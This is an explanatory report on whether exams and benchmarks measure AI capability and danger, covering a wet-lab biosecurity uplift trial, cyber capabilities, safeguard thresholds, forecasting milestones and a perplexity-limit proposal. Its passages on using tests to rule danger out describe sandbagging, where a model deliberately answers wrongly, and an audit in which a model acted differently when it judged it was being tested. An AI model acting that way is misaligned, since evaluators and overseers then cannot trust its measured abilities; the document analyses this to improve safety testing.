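The result surprised experts. Before anyone knew the result, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast what share of each group would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. Models' high test scores can't fully explain these errors, because the virologists also greatly overestimated how well beginners would do without AI.

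### Hands-on skill or bad advice

Some laboratory skills, such as keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells look healthy, are hard to learn from text. Biologists call this tacit knowledge, and it is the usual argument against inferring danger from written tests. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, therefore counts uplift as real only if AI improves a beginner's practical skills. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show what to do.

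Hong, Kleinman and colleagues also suggest that beginners got less out of the models than an expert would. Experts write the questions on tests like the VCT in precise technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have helped.

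*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis, found that the models were partly responsible for the lack of uplift. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. One core task began with choosing materials, which required a computer but no manual skill. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded.

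The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The higher figure may overstate how well the others would have done, since people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, much of the failure came from bad advice on a problem that a written test could have included. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the gap between tests and laboratory results may have narrowed.

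SecureBio scientists also doubt that tacit knowledge offers much protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that people can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think the easiest routes to harm need only the basic skills. The trial partly supports their view, because more than half of the participants without AI taught themselves to grow cells. But only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks, even with free materials and equipment and eight weeks to practise.

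No public trial seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. The forecasters expected about 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in 2026, and 11% in 2030. In October 2026, the University of Virginia School of Data Science announced a $3.4 million grant to study how benchmark scores relate to real laboratory capabilities (*Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*).

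### Using a test to rule danger out

A written test may still help show that a model is safe. A model that can't answer questions about why an experiment failed is unlikely to be much help to a beginner whose experiment fails. AI companies used to rely on this argument, according to an essay by one of the trial's researchers (published by METR, 2026). As long as models scored below experts on biology benchmarks, the scores helped to rule out serious risk.

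A test can be much better at ruling danger out than at establishing it. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 models could seriously help an attacker, and that 19 of those 20 pass a test, as do 40 of the 80 harmless models. Of the 41 models that fail, only one is dangerous, so failing lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 2%. Of the 59 that pass, 19 are dangerous, so passing raises that probability only to 32%.

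Saturation removes this benefit. If all 100 models pass, the chance that a given model is dangerous is still 20%, the same as before the test. This is roughly what happened in 2025, when leading models overtook experts on most biology benchmarks.

Researchers can write a harder test, as Laurent, White and Rodriques (2026) did with a successor to LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research. Models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on the new version, depending on the type of question. But failing a harder test is less reassuring, because a model might be dangerous without being good enough to pass. If only half of the 20 dangerous models passed, and none of the harmless ones did, 10 of the 90 models that failed would still be dangerous (11%).

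A low score also rules out danger only if the model answered as well as it could. On one benchmark, Zhang, Knight and colleagues scored refusals as zero, which makes sense for measuring how much help a user receives but could hide the model's knowledge. Developers can avoid this by testing a version without safeguards. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers, is harder to deal with. If half of the dangerous models in the original example failed on purpose, 10 of the 50 models that failed would be dangerous, or 20%, the same share as before the test.

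It isn't clear how likely this is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledges that they might have stronger ones, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites an Anthropic audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The audit examined behaviour, not knowledge of biology, so it isn't evidence of sandbagging on tests like the VCT, but it does show that developers can't assume a model behaves the same way when it thinks someone is testing it.

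Sandbagging can only lower a score, so it matters little for tests that leading models already pass. It matters more for the harder tests that replace them and for thresholds that models have not yet reached.

METR's essay recommends running large trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million spent on LAB-Bench, but it occupied a team of four for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Trials can also give false reassurance, since participants may take a long time to learn how to use a model well. The Active Site trial tested only beginners, and a model might help a team of experts in ways that a trial of undergraduates would not reveal.

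### Hacking contests and real software

Hacking's closest equivalent to an exam is a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The organisers know that the system has a weakness that lets players reach the text, whereas someone looking for flaws in real software doesn't know whether there are any to find.

The difference became important in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company gave access only to selected organisations, which used the model to secure their own software. It said the model had found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. A month later, many security specialists thought the alarm was excessive, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

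Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence in June 2026. It distinguished two abilities that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in a program, and exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to crash the program or take control of it.

Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws. On a combined score from about fifteen benchmarks, it was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some observers had thought the two models were equally good, partly because both scored near the maximum on several older tests. The difference became obvious only on newer tests where neither model was near the maximum.

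Longer tasks also separated the models better. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement in capture-the-flag challenges but significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. In November 2025, the institute estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

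The model's advantage at finding flaws is less certain. Serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spent on running them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages here are probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter.

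Finding a software flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it, and an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaw. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like Mythos Preview's became widely available, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

### Weaknesses that no exam asks about

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps internet traffic private. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography in use. The companies say these weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards, which use different mathematics to withstand future quantum computers. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. Both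 plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

No human credential would have given a clear warning of this. A cryptography exam might ask students to break a deliberately weakened system, but it could not have tested for weaknesses that no examiner knew of. The gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and the new theorems of 2026 suggested that models were becoming very good at mathematics, but they did not show which cryptographic methods had weaknesses, or whether any did.

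Credentials would also have been a poor guide to Mythos Preview's abilities. Some security certificates require candidates to break into practice machines, which is much closer to real hacking than a bar exam is to a lawyer's work. Passing such a test could have shown that a model had basic hacking skills, but it could not have distinguished Mythos Preview from weaker models that also passed, just as the saturated contests did not distinguish it from GPT-5.5. The companies learned about the cryptographic weaknesses by giving their models the real problem.

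### How developers decide on safeguards

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds of dangerous capability and specify the safeguards a model needs once it crosses them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that the model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, "with some uncertainty".

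Scores on knowledge tests contribute to such judgements but can't settle them, because neither threshold is defined by a test score. Anthropic released the model as Fable 5.1, which has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, and Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards and which vetted organisations can apply to use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version.

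Developers of open models also use scores to compare a new model with those people can already download. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* notes that its model did no better on WMDP than similar open models. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much risk a single release adds. But if every developer used only this comparison, open models could gradually become dangerous without any one release appearing to add much risk.

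Some mistakes in these decisions do far more harm than others. The forecasters in the Active Site study estimated a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. They raised this to 0.7% when asked to imagine that a new trial had found a fivefold uplift. If such an outbreak cost $1 trillion, the extra 0.4 percentage points would amount to an expected loss of $4 billion. Safeguards that prevented a tenth of that loss would be worth $400 million. A developer can therefore have good reason to add safeguards when a test leaves real doubt about whether a model is dangerous.

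False alarms do much less harm, but there are many more of them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and some of the requests they caught were harmless. Suppose they affected 4% of a million sessions, each from a different user, and ten of those users were planning an attack. Of the 40,000 affected sessions, at least 39,990 would belong to innocent people. Users whose sessions were affected still received an answer from a weaker model, but a scientist working on a vaccine may have needed the stronger one.

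Anthropic responded that August by cutting Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used in medicine or in an attack.

METR's essay advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since both trials and safeguards take months. Using safeguards early also gives developers time to reduce false alarms. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards if later evidence is worse than expected. It can't do this once people have downloaded the model, so an open release needs stronger evidence of safety beforehand.

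## Exam milestones in AI forecasts

Companies that build safeguards before their models need them rely on forecasts, as do governments that prepare for job losses. A useful forecast names an event that people will recognise when it happens, such as an AI passing a human exam. AI has mostly passed these exams earlier than forecasters expected. Forecasters have found it harder to judge what would follow, sometimes predicting too much change and sometimes too little.

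### Jobs, degrees and school years

An early alternative to exams was to test AI on jobs. In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", Nilsson wrote in a passage that appears in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. He proposed measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that programs could do. In 2012, Ben Goertzel suggested waiting for a robot that could enrol at a university, attend classes as people do and earn a degree. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, ranked the employment test as more demanding than the university test.

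Nilsson's test is closer to what most people want to know, but it gives little warning, because employers will presumably have noticed by the time programs can do half of all jobs. It also requires someone to judge whether a program could do a job that nobody has yet given it, whereas an exam produces a result as soon as someone marks it.

In January 2020, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question about when developers would announce the first "weakly general" AI. The full text, which appears in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), requires a single system to do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do:

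- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd questions, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university admission exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

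The limit on training data guards against contamination, but it makes the SAT condition very hard to check. Developers train models on much of the web, where old exams are common, and rarely publish a list of what they used. In February 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 2026. By October, Metaculus' estimate was 17 October 2027. The date moved later while models improved, perhaps because forecasters had begun to doubt that anyone would test all four conditions. Someone who read only the question's title might have thought that general AI was getting further away.

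The best-known series of human milestones for AI comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Its section *From GPT-4 to AGI* compares GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high schooler who beats most students on the SAT and AP exams. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, developers increased "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, by a factor of roughly 30,000 to a million. Aschenbrenner expected another increase of about 100,000 times by the end of 2027, and therefore an equally large jump in ability, which would probably produce models that could outperform people with PhDs.

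This reasoning assumes that the rungs are evenly spaced, but nobody knows whether they are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that test scores can usually show which of two models is better but not how much better. The ladder can also lead readers to credit a model with everything else a pupil of that age can do. GPT-4, unlike a high schooler, could not remember last week's lessons. Lawfare called the comparison with a high schooler the first "leap of faith" in Aschenbrenner's argument, because the rest builds on it.

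Aschenbrenner called the analogy highly imperfect. He argued that to do jobs, models would need long-term memory, the ability to use a computer, and the ability to work on a project for weeks, as well as the skills that exams test. With those additions, he thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws on the tests psychologists use to study human intelligence. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems on ten abilities worth 10 points each. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing new long-term memories, a gap that a bar exam would not reveal.

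*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the points because a total lets exceptional strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. For example, a lawyer who forgot every client overnight could not make up for it by knowing more law. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give GPT-5 a score of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, so a forecaster should not read 57% as the share of jobs that GPT-5 could do.

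### Tests that models passed early

In 2021, researchers released MATH, a set of problems from secondary-school mathematics competitions. The best models solved about 5% of them. The researchers thought it would be impractical to reach high scores by making models bigger, and that new algorithms would probably be needed. That August, professional forecasters predicted the best score for June 2022. The actual result, about 50%, was above the top of their range, according to Situational Awareness.

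A larger exercise in 2022 had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions and others were "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The table shows the probability each group gave to what later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
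|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a 2.3% probability sometimes happens, so the Olympiad result alone does not prove that the superforecasters were wrong. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, but models' scores tend to rise together, so they are weaker evidence than four independent errors would be. The participants overestimated progress in producing hydrogen with renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious about all technology.

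More recent forecasts also underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked predictions made since early 2025, including Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

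Todd attributes part of this error to thinking in percentage points. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects two more points every six months will predict 10% after another 18 months. If the score instead doubles every six months, it will be 32% by then. Doubling has to stop before the score reaches 100%, but the forecast will already be much too low by that point.

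Forecasters were even further off about new mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026.

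The next table sets out what forecasters expected to follow from some exam-type milestones.

| Milestone | Forecast | Date met | What the forecaster expected to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | Metaculus: all four conditions by 2026 (median in February 2025) | Score reached in 2023, but question still open in October 2025 | Recognition that AI was "weakly general" |
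| About 50% on MATH | Professionals in August 2021: a lower score in June 2022 | June 2022 | No stated consequence |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | Superforecasters in 2022: 2.3% chance by July 2025 | July 2025 | No stated consequence |
| PhD-level score on GPQA | Aschenbrenner in 2024: within a generation or two of models | By 2025 | AI that can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 |
| 32% on FrontierMath | Todd in August 2025: end of 2026 | By the end of 2025 | Most of the economy continuing as normal for a while |

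Aschenbrenner was right about GPQA, and the deadline for the prediction about AI researchers is still a year away. Todd's prediction about FrontierMath was a year late, but the one about the economy has been right so far.

### What a pass leads to

Forecasters can correctly predict how AI will do on a test but misjudge the consequences. Hinton correctly expected AI to become good at reading scans but did not expect hospitals to want more radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small unofficial tally, listed five prominent predictions as settled by August 2026. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The four that failed were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year.

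Five predictions are far too few to establish a pattern, especially since the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones. Some of the failed predictions may also have been wrong mainly about timing. Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code by September 2026. Todd found that when leaders of AI companies said something would happen within six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

People can also underestimate what a pass means. AI was solving famous open problems by the time it reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of hard problems with known answers. Todd had expected a wider gap between solving such problems and having new ideas.

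Skill at predicting scores may not help much with the larger questions. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how much risk they saw in the next century. The best short-term forecasters therefore did not agree on whether AI would lead to disaster, and their record gives little reason to trust any one view.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described three scenarios for AI in 2030. They asked people how likely each was and, separately, what would happen to the US economy. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap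 and reliable as a person.

On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to the moderate or rapid scenario. Yet the median economist predicted economic growth of 2.5% a year, slightly above the usual medium-term forecast of 2.0%. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% in 2050. The share of adults in the labour force would fall from about 62% to 55% by then, and AI would cause roughly half of the decline.

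The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives the economists' reasons: they expected companies to take years to adopt AI, as they had with electricity, and thought shortages of power and chips would limit growth. The economists were much less sure about the rapid scenario, where their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-term economy mainly because they differed on what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they differed on how fast AI would improve. Even if everyone agreed on when AI would pass every professional exam, most of the disagreement about growth and jobs would probably remain. METR (2025) described a similar problem with tests of whether AI can do AI research. Experts disagreed about what the results implied, so METR and the Forecasting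 Research Institute ran a pilot survey to find out where the experts' views differed.

It is too early to check the forecasts for 2030. According to Todd, AI had not had large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026, which is what most forecasters had expected. They deserve only modest credit, because predictions of little change are usually right over short periods. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change.

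The same forecasters underestimated how much customers would use and pay for AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected workers to be using AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. They also underestimated AI's test scores, but they have not so far underestimated its effect on the economy as a whole.

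### How a milestone loses information

Even a well-chosen milestone can become uninformative before any model reaches it. The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Suppose some models are useful to a law firm and others are not. When a model passes an exam, the odds that it is useful change as follows:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of useful models / pass rate of other models)

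Suppose one model in ten is useful to a law firm, and that useful models pass a professional exam 60% of the time and the others 5%. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is useful by 12, from 1:9 to 12:9, which raises the probability from 10% to 57%. Now suppose that a few years later, developers have trained all their models on similar questions, and the pass rates are 99% and 95%. A pass now multiplies the odds by only 1.04, so the probability stays at about 10%. The exam and the firm's needs have not changed, but most models that aren't useful to the firm now pass too.

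Forecasting questions often ask when the *first* AI will pass, which weakens the evidence further. Suppose ten developers each enter one model at the original pass rates. The chance that at least one model passes is 40% if none of them is useful (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 75% if one of them is (1 − 0.4 × 0.95⁹). Learning that an AI has passed therefore multiplies the odds that the group includes a useful model by about 1.9 instead of 12. This assumes that the models pass or fail independently and that the forecaster doesn't know which one passed.

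A forecaster who chooses a milestone has to guess what pass rates will be when a model reaches it. Metaculus limited the SAT exams allowed in the training data, which was a sensible attempt to keep useless models from passing but made the result almost impossible to verify.

### The case for human yardsticks

Exams still have advantages for forecasters. They are public, and an outside body writes the questions and sets the pass mark before any model takes them, so a developer cannot move the mark after a disappointing result. The scenarios in the economic survey are closer to real work, but respondents had to choose whichever fitted best overall, and people may well disagree in 2030 about which one came true.

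In a chapter for the OECD, Davis notes that researchers have validated human tests meticulously, but for use on people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly points out that a standard procedure lets others repeat a result but doesn't show that the test measures the same ability in a machine. Repeatability is still valuable, since forecasters can't settle a question if every tester gets a different answer.

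A fixed standard can also restrain exaggerated claims. The same paper notes that none of the 2025 models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested would count as AGI under their definition, because it requires a model to match people across the full range of abilities. A company could not meet that requirement by announcing another exam result.

Exam milestones make AI progress easier for the public, including lawmakers, to follow. A legislator who has never heard of FrontierMath knows what it takes to become a lawyer. But this familiarity also makes mistaken readings of that progress more influential, because the legislator will probably assume that a model that passes the bar exam has a lawyer's other abilities, and may make policy on that basis. Lawfare warns that a belief in imminent superintelligence could be used to justify nationalising AI companies or banning some models.

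### Forecasts based on task length

METR's time horizon replaces the exam with a length of time. METR records how long people take to do each task, then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and α sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when t equals h. If α is 1, the odds of success are h/t, so a model with a one-hour horizon has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, on a task that takes a person 15 minutes.

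Forecasters have relied heavily on hours of work, which are easier to relate to a job than exam marks are. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extended METR's trend to estimate when a company would have a "superhuman coder", able to do any programming task its best engineer could, but faster and more cheaply. Todd reports that events have since moved 70–90% as quickly as in the AI 2027 scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* included forecasts of both the time horizon and AGI.

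Forecasters have still underestimated the pace of AI progress since switching to task length as a measure. Most expected models to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but models reached that level in April.

The measure is also somewhat arbitrary. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular person. METR's engineers completed tasks from maintaining its code about ten times as fast as the people it timed. Equal increases in time also don't represent equal increases in ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719. If ability rose in proportion to minutes, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI.

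Doing better on short tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every short task it failed, its estimated horizon would have been about 25% shorter. The curve has a single slope for all tasks, so perfect results on short tasks make it steeper, and it drops to 50% at a shorter task length. This has little effect on the overall trend, but it is a good reason not to read much into small differences between models.

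In earlier forecasts, the AI 2027 team used METR's measurements to predict when a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Most of METR's tasks are fairly tidy software problems, and the best models are near the upper end of the range these tasks cover, where the estimates are least certain. The team's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) also draws on uplift and revenue, which don't depend on a fixed set of tasks.

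### Forecasts based on paid work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to Nilsson's idea because it counts the freelance projects that AI completes to a client's standard. This makes it more relevant to forecasting job losses than an exam or a time horizon. But it can't show whether clients will replace freelancers, and people have to inspect every project.

A test of paid work also gives little information in the early years. The best system completed only 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, so models from 2023 would almost certainly all have scored close to zero, but the bar exam could already separate GPT-3.5 from GPT-4 in 2023. Exams are therefore more useful while models are weak, and tests of paid work become more useful as exams saturate.

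Revenue is simpler to track and reflects what customers think AI is worth. But it also rises when a company finds more users for the same model, and it doesn't show whether customers are replacing employees or buying tools for them.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Some policies require a measure that still works far above human level, where most exams stop being useful. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web, they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

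To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a passage one word at a time (in practice, one token) and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the first word a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Its perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as it would be if four words were equally likely. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

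Perplexity is attractive to a regulator because it takes little compute to calculate and needs no graders, who might disagree about the result. It also has no pass mark, and it can keep falling after a model predicts text better than people do, although no model can predict text perfectly.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also thought a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This is plausible because such training can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could then stay within the limit while its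 models became more dangerous.

A developer normally gains from a good exam score, and may train a model on similar questions to get one. Under a limit, it would instead gain from making the model look like a worse predictor than it is. Regulators would have to check for deliberately poor results, known as sandbagging, as safety testers already do.

It would also be hard to decide where to set the limit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares prediction error to human reaction time, which is easy to measure precisely and is loosely related to intelligence. Halving a model's perplexity does not make it twice as capable, just as reacting twice as fast does not make someone twice as clever. The same fall in perplexity might improve ability a little at one level and a lot at another. Companies that agreed on such a limit would still need to test directly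 for abilities like finding unknown flaws in software.
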